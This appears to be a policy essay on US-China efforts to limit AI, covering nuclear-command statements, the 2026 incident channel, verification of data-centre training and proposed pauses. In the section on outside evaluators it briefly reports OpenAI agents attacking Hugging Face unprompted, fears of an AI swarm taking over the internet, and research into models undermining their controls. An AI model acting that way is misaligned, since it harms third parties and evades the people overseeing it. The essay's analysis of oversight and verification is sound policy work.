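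On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. Twelve days later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI, which President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold. In September, at a conference in Seoul, about 60 governments endorsed a document on military AI that included the nuclear promise. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document.

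Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their published accounts of the meeting, in which Russia took no part.

The order of events looks like a small success for Osgood's method. The United States took a step, invited China to match it, and got a matching statement more than two years later. The American request was also easier to make because Washington had already accepted the same rule.

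But China gave up very little by agreeing. Xi had been calling for human control of AI in general since 2023, and there is no public evidence that China planned to let a computer launch its missiles. American diplomats had also been pressing Beijing privately to discuss nuclear weapons. China had suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A statement of principle let Xi cooperate a little in his last meeting with Biden without reopening the question of how many warheads China was building. The 2022 promise probably supplied the wording and made it harder for China to explain a refusal, but it is hard to credit the promise with more than that.

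The Lima statement was also narrower than the 2022 promise. The 2022 text would require human involvement when an AI system sorts satellite data and warns a president of incoming missiles, because that work informs his decision. The Lima statement covered only the decision itself, so a president could comply with it even if he had ten minutes to act and only a machine's warning to go on. Neither government can check what software the other uses in its command system. The statement's main value is that a government could not later automate a launch without breaking a public commitment.

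### China's proposals for governing AI

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023. In it, China called for keeping AI under human control, testing systems according to their risk, giving developing countries a larger say, and holding discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI. It also opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China the day before.

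This proposal set out terms, and the most specific ones asked other governments to stop doing something. American officials could read it as an attempt to link AI safety to chip exports, much as their predecessors suspected that Gorbachev's test moratorium was aimed at SDI.

Two weeks later, China joined the United States and other governments in signing a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two nonbinding resolutions, an American one on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build up their own AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

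China made a more concrete proposal on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang called for a world AI cooperation organisation, which Beijing wanted to base in Shanghai. Xi, the head of state, repeated the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. By then the Trump administration had made clear that it opposed this kind of body. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

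China wanted the organisation to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI, but it did not offer to limit its own models or military systems. It could have got everything it asked for and gone on developing AI as before, so the American refusal does not show that the United States missed a chance to restrain China.

### Trump's plan to check the biological weapons ban

At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by building an AI verification system that everyone could trust. This was a change for an American president, since the George W. Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement on verifying the convention in 2001.

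Trump also proposed treaty terms, but he specified almost none of them. He did not explain what information the AI system would use, who would run it or whether anyone would visit laboratories. AI could plausibly search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for odd patterns, but it would have trouble telling defensive research from weapons work. An accused government would also have little reason to trust an American system's findings unless it could examine how the system worked.

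The AI outcomes that Washington and Beijing announced a year later did not include the plan.

### The White House summit of September 2026

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing in May. In July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI, according to *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (Global Times, 2026).

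At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Xi's remark resembles a proposal of terms, but he did not offer to stop or delay anything, so Trump had nothing definite to accept or reject.

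Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took to mean without new guardrails. The newspaper reported that he was arguing for unfettered development to preserve the American lead. His objection, familiar from the arms talks, was that a limit on the most advanced systems would restrict the leading country more than the one behind it, just as equal ceilings would have required the Soviet Union to give up more missiles in 1977.

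The two governments still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their texts, printed together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government used "AI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use Trump's term. If so, the Chinese government did not follow the agreement in its own English text.

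Officials had prepared the result in private. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and American teams discussed AI alongside trade the weekend before the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel. Xi's public appeal for human control therefore can't have produced the result.

Some people compared the channel to the hotline of 1963. Leaders know when they are in a crisis, so a hotline needs few rules about when to use it. An AI incident is harder to recognise and more embarrassing to report. A government might have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a system, and so reveal how capable the system was. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side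 would have to tell the other.

Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Comparing tests could reduce the risk of an accident, but neither government would have to delay a model that failed one.

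### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, before the three-way meeting with Putin on nuclear weapons. That day Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed to be managed carefully. Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

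Trump sounded more flexible when he talked to reporters about Xi. He said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. These remarks are compatible with his speech if he objects to an international regulator but would accept a modest deal with China, though he did not describe such a deal. 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions.

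Bessent reported the only specific result. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Bessent's two phrases differ in meaning, however. Warships already carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor might react too late. A rule about "any" military decision would forbid this, but a rule about "major" actions probably would not. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the related question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, an army could let AI choose hundreds of targets and still comply.

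The Chinese account is more cautious. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. Bessent may have been describing something the leaders said during the talks, or he may have turned Xi's usual phrase into a firmer promise than Xi intended. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

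This makes it weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments published. Xi could later deny agreeing to Bessent's version without contradicting his own government's account. When *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on the agreement on 28 November, neither government had explained how it would work.

China does seem willing to make written statements about military AI. About a week after Shenzhen, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي* (2026). But supporting future rules is easier than accepting one, and China does not expect to fight the Netherlands.

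### The November dialogue

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be held, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, gave no date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, later gave 27 November as the date for the talks. It counted the September talks, led by Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, as the first round. Writing on 24 November, when the talks were still ahead, Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么* that they should turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. Press reports from the following days do not establish whether officials met on the 27th or what they decided.

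On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, a senior Chinese diplomat in Washington, called for closer coordination on AI safety and other subjects, according to United Daily News' *美國會就職前* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the offers limited

None of these offers clearly stopped a government from doing something it would otherwise have done. The table sorts them by form, and two of the four forms have no examples. No leader has offered restraint on AI that lasts only while the rival shows the same restraint, or restraint that begins once the rival agrees to match it.

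| Offer | Form | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French promise on nuclear decisions, 2022 | Closest to an act already ordered, since it had no conditions | Nothing new; it restated existing policy |
| Xi's governance initiative, 2023 | Proposal of terms | Nothing |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions, 2024 | Joint statement, not an offer by one side | No known plan |
| China's world AI organisation, 2025 | Proposal of terms | Nothing |
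| Trump's biological weapons plan, 2025 | Proposal of terms, with few terms | Nothing |
| Xi's call for human control, September 2026 | Closest to a proposal of terms | Nothing |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Joint agreement | Possibly some secrecy about accidents |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Joint agreement, as Bessent described it | Unknown without a definition of "major" actions |

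The Shenzhen agreement has the most potential to impose a limit, because the American and Chinese armed forces both want to use AI to act faster. In September 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would still be involved, but might do little more than press a button.

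Even so, the United States may not have conceded much, because a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A law would bind future presidents more firmly than a remark on television. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human responsibility and judgment as the military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them.

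Washington's restrictions on China had the most direct effect of any measure on either country's AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. If he is right, offering to let China buy more H200s would give Washington little leverage.

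### How each side reads the other's motives

American officials describe Chinese AI as a threat and argue for staying ahead of it. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous", blamed them for AI-based attacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins." On this view, a Chinese call for restraint is suspect because China is behind and would benefit if the United States slowed down.

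Chinese officials accuse Washington of trying to keep them behind. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. She answered that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive groups, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Chinese officials can cite the American chip rules as evidence, and Congress may soon add to those rules. American lawmakers want to use the annual defence bill to tighten the controls, require location tracking in exported chips and stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through cloud services, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* (2026).

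Good relations between Trump and Xi have not settled the AI issue. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bush and Gorbachev also trusted each other in 1991, but they were giving up weapons that both had largely stopped wanting, whereas Trump and Xi both want better AI.

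Distrust may therefore be only part of the obstacle. If Trump means that the winner of the race wins everything, his position is closer to the Deadlock that Evangelista found in the disarmament talks of 1955, and proof of Xi's sincerity would not persuade him to slow down. A rule on military decisions could be different. Bessent insisted that keeping a human involved has "nothing to do with competition", and a government that believes this can accept such a rule without giving up its place in the race.

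## What a public offer to limit AI would need

A leader who offered to slow AI development would have to name an activity that the government can stop and that the rival can verify has stopped. This was easier for Kennedy in 1963, because he controlled every American nuclear test and Soviet instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere. An American or Chinese leader would be making promises about private companies, whose work happens indoors and is harder for a rival to detect.

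### How AI differs from missiles and nuclear tests

In 1991 Bush could order the armed forces to scrap nuclear shells because the government owned them. Private companies build the most advanced American AI models, so a president would need their consent or a legal power to stop them. The companies may not be free to slow down together, either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. The Chinese government probably has more informal ways to pressure its companies, but foreigners would struggle to tell whether it had used them.

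Software is also easy to copy. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a company that deletes it in front of witnesses can keep another copy. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American products this way, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*. China's embassy has called such accusations baseless.

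Civilian and military uses of AI overlap, as they do in research on germs. A bank and a military hacker can use the same model to find security flaws. A limit on military AI alone would leave both countries free to develop most of what their armed forces want, but extending it to all AI would also slow medicine and business.

AI also changes faster than missiles did. Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Negotiators took more than two years to finish SALT II after Carter's 1977 proposal. An AI treaty that took as long might limit models that no longer mattered. A leader could announce a limit much sooner, but would still have to revise it often.

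### What outsiders can see

Companies train the largest models on many thousands of specialised chips in big data centres, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Satellites can photograph the buildings and detect the heat in infrared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites and with suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many other specialised parts. A foreign government therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a very large site and estimating its capacity.

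Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. They may be training a new model or running a finished one for customers (inference). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban large-scale training but let companies keep running existing services. According to the draft's notes, monitoring a site's power use, heat and network traffic from outside can provide "some clues". The draft would also allow limits on how fast chips exchange data, because large training runs depend on fast links between many chips. But an inspector would have to go inside to check those limits, and the owner's machines would be less flexible.

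*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that readings of energy use are difficult to interpret when a data centre mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and other kinds. It rates joint monitoring of the gates more favourably, as highly feasible within two years, and compares it to the monitoring under START. Guards at the gates can check that nobody removes chips, and cameras inside can show whether anyone adds or alters them, but neither would reveal which program was running.

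A government might also hide chips. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency examine the designs of nuclear plants, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests similar checks for hidden rooms in data centres. Companies are getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller sites, which satellites could easily miss. Whistleblowers and records of each chip's owners could still help to find these sites. But smugglers have already taken some advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies rent others abroad, which inspections in China would not cover.

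Nuclear inspectors already use several of these methods, but the versions for AI are mostly still designs. None of them could detect a researcher thinking of a better training method during a halt.

### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

People who work inside a company can see much more than satellites can. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like" access to check whether it followed its own safety rules. He was responding partly to an incident that July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

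The evaluators were the first of Amodei's three steps to slow down AI without halting it. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they could solve the problem of verification. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, a company's version of a unilateral initiative. On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

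Starting on 15 October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It wanted trusted outsiders to see that evidence and publish their conclusions.

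OpenAI's response on 16 November was narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo would send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR would look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce would spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

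Critics said that the programme was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, pointed out that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who is not on an approved list. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* added that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the programme a retreat. The published terms support them, though they may have held a grudge. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of access and that it expects to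 expand the programme.

The exchange produced a quick promise followed by a slower, smaller step, much like the partial reciprocity Goldstein and Freeman found between governments. Anthropic's offer may not have been the main cause. OpenAI was under pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and it presented its programme as a way to meet the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement both companies signed in September. Nobody had defined "employee-like access" in advance, which made it easier to deliver less. Anthropic's openness was also limited. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and Anthropic gave its other evaluators much less freedom than it gave METR.

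Governments would find even this kind of exchange much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI operate under the same laws, compete for the same staff and could both admit METR. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how other companies become more interested in a responsible practice once job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. The Chinese government faces no such pressure from the United States and is unlikely to let an American nonprofit into a Chinese AI company. The evaluators also didn't require either company to slow down, so the exchange is little evidence of whether a rival would match a pause.

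### Five possible offers

The table compares five offers that a leader could make. Only the United States could make the fifth, because it controls the chips that China wants.

| Offer | What the rival could see | Cost to an insincere leader | Can the leader reverse it? | Loss if the rival gives nothing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions | Almost nothing | Low | Yes, in secret | Very small |
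| Share reports of AI incidents | The reports, but not what they leave out | Moderate if the reports are detailed | Only for future reports | Some secrets |
| Open a data centre to inspectors | One site | Moderate, or low if the site is unimportant | Yes, but inspectors keep what they have learned | Some industrial secrets |
| Pause the largest training runs for three months | Little without inspectors | High if a run was due, otherwise low | Yes, it ends by itself | Up to three months of progress |
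| Sell China better chips in return for limits on AI | The sales | High for a leader who wants to stay far ahead | Only for future sales | A lasting gain in Chinese computing power |

A broader promise on nuclear weapons would be worth making for safety, even though it would prove little about a leader's intentions. It could extend Biden and Xi's 2024 statement to the warning systems that inform launch decisions. According to The Straits Times, American and Chinese security experts have already proposed red lines around nuclear systems, because an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether it was under attack.

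Incident reports can benefit the sender even without a reply. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by accident, an early warning might prevent Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. The channel that Trump and Xi set up in September still needs a rule about what to report. Either leader could announce a rule for his own country and send the first reports. He could leave out the worst cases, but the victim of an attack on an outside target may discover it anyway. A rival who caught him hiding an attack would have good reason to distrust his other reports.

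Opening a data centre would be the closest equivalent to Reagan's invitation to the Nevada test site. A leader could easily choose an unimportant building, and the Soviet visit to former American biological weapons laboratories in 1972 showed how little such a tour can prove. Letting the rival choose from several large sites would be more convincing. The visit could also include an experiment in which the hosts run training and inference at different times and the visitors use power and network readings to try to tell which is running. American and Soviet scientists did something similar when they measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. The companies would need to protect customer data and their own model designs, but METR's arrangement with Anthropic shows that outsiders can do useful work without seeing either.

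A pause in large training runs would come closest to limiting AI itself. It would also raise the same suspicion American officials had about Gorbachev's test moratorium, because companies might have just finished their largest runs and be busy testing the results. A leader could reduce this suspicion by stating what size of run the pause covers, naming the data centres involved and letting outsiders monitor them. Without inspectors, a rival could see that a data centre was still drawing power, but not whether its owner had stopped training.

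Easing chip controls is the riskiest offer. China could accept the chips and then break its promise, and the United States could not get the chips back. The signal is also less clear than it looks, because American companies profit from the sales. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful type of chip to China in January 2026, according to PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?*, although Beijing had not promised any limit on AI in return. Beijing may therefore expect further sales without making concessions. In a safer version, the United States would deliver a few chips at a time to data centres whose gates both countries watched, and stop deliveries if China refused an inspection.

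Sharing incident reports and opening a data centre to inspection look like the best places to start. Each gives the rival something to examine, and neither could reduce the first mover's lead by much.

### An illustration: a three-month pause that the rival ignores

A country's lead can be measured by how long its rival would need to reach its current level. According to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*, Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", without saying how many months. We can first consider a hypothetical lead of 12 months, and then one of only four.

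In the simplest case, American companies make no progress during a three-month pause while Chinese companies continue at full speed, so the American lead shrinks by three months.

| What happens | Lead left if it began at 12 months | Lead left if it began at 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| China ignores the whole pause | 9 months | 1 month |
| China ignores it, but the United States notices and stops after one month | 11 months | 3 months |
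| China ignores it, but advances at half speed because it has less to copy | 10.5 months | 2.5 months |
| China ignores it, and the United States pauses for another three months | 6 months | China leads by 2 months |

A three-month pause would use up a quarter of a 12-month lead over China but three quarters of a four-month lead. A president who believed the lead was 12 months could pause and wait to see what Beijing did. A president who believed it was four months would want proof within the first month that China had paused too, which satellites could not provide.

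The simple case probably exaggerates the loss. The pause would cover only the largest training runs, so American companies could keep testing models, improving their methods and preparing the next run. They might recover some of the lost time afterwards. That would make the pause safer, but it would also give Beijing a reason to say nothing had really stopped.

The table also treats every month as equally valuable. If AI is speeding up AI research, three months at the frontier in 2027 could bring much more progress than three months did in 2024. That would make it more dangerous both to fall behind and to rush ahead without understanding the systems. The table also leaves out a possible benefit of the pause. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Three months would provide only a small part of that benefit, but the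 United States would keep it even if China did nothing.

### Why people disagree about the lead

In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. The US Commerce Department estimated in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought a Chinese company usually matches the best new American model in six to 18 months. In September 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said China was "nanoseconds" behind, but he wanted to sell chips to China.

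These people were partly measuring different things. Companies wait different lengths of time before releasing finished models, and the best American laboratories may have stronger models that outsiders cannot test. MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* reports that Chinese companies concentrate on models anyone can download, which trail the best American ones by only a few months. It also reports a Stanford estimate that the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026, but this is a difference in test scores and does not convert directly into months.

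Countries can also lead in different parts of AI. The United States has better chips and more of them, while China has cheaper electricity for its AI companies and wants to spread AI through its economy. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of Amodei's proposal, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, two governments might each think they are behind and refuse to pause first.

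### Whether the leader or the follower should make the offer

The best argument for an American offer is that the stronger side risks less if its concession goes unanswered, which also favoured Bush's offer in 1991. American restraint may also slow Chinese companies that learn from American models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, especially because China would have to advance the frontier by itself if American companies slowed down. He may be right, since it is usually easier to catch up using a known method than to find a new one, though the argument weakens as Chinese laboratories improve.

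A Chinese offer would be harder to dismiss as an attempt to catch up, at least if China alone stopped. American officials might still say that China had stopped only because it lacked chips. China would also risk falling further behind.

China might do better to offer restraint in an area where it is strong. It could promise that its companies would not publish the weights of their most capable models until those models had passed safety tests. Outsiders could easily spot a violation, because the model would be available to download. The promise would also require some sacrifice, since cheap and widely used Chinese models give Beijing influence abroad. But it would not slow the training of models that China kept for itself.

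Opponents argue that neither country should offer a pause. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that a pause would delay its benefits. He proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Trump goes much further and opposes any global controls that would slow AI. Better inspections alone would probably not change his mind.

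The timing is also poor. Bidgood and Revill advise acting when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation, but this would be difficult with AI because neither country has reached a point where it would naturally pause. AI companies keep building larger data centres, and they expect their next models to be far more valuable than the present ones.

An offer could also fail if it comes with measures against the rival. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei combined his call to slow down with support for restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He argued that the restrictions would protect the American lead while companies slowed down. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw an attempt to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in the blogger Alberto's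 *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Osgood warned against issuing threats and promises together, and a president who announced a pause and tighter chip controls in one speech would probably face the same accusation.

### Pauses that depend on the other side

A conditional pause would avoid some of these risks by starting only when both countries were ready. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause "if and only if it included all relevant parties", a question he credits to the writer Scott Alexander. The answer would matter because someone who fears only Chinese cheating could accept such a pause if inspectors could verify it, while someone who thinks AI's benefits are too great to delay would still refuse.

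*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much more detailed, but it sets out terms for a treaty rather than a step that one leader could take. A president could borrow its distinction between training and inference for a smaller offer. He might offer to stop the largest US training runs for three months, starting on a fixed date, if China agrees to do the same and both countries admit inspectors beforehand. He would lose nothing if Xi refused, though Xi would learn little about the president's sincerity.

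Inspectors would need time to find the large data centres, install cameras and agree on what counted as training. They could not do this during a three-month pause, and a country with a four-month lead could not safely stop training and then wait for them. A leader who wanted a pause would therefore have to open data centres to inspectors before it began, while companies were still training there.
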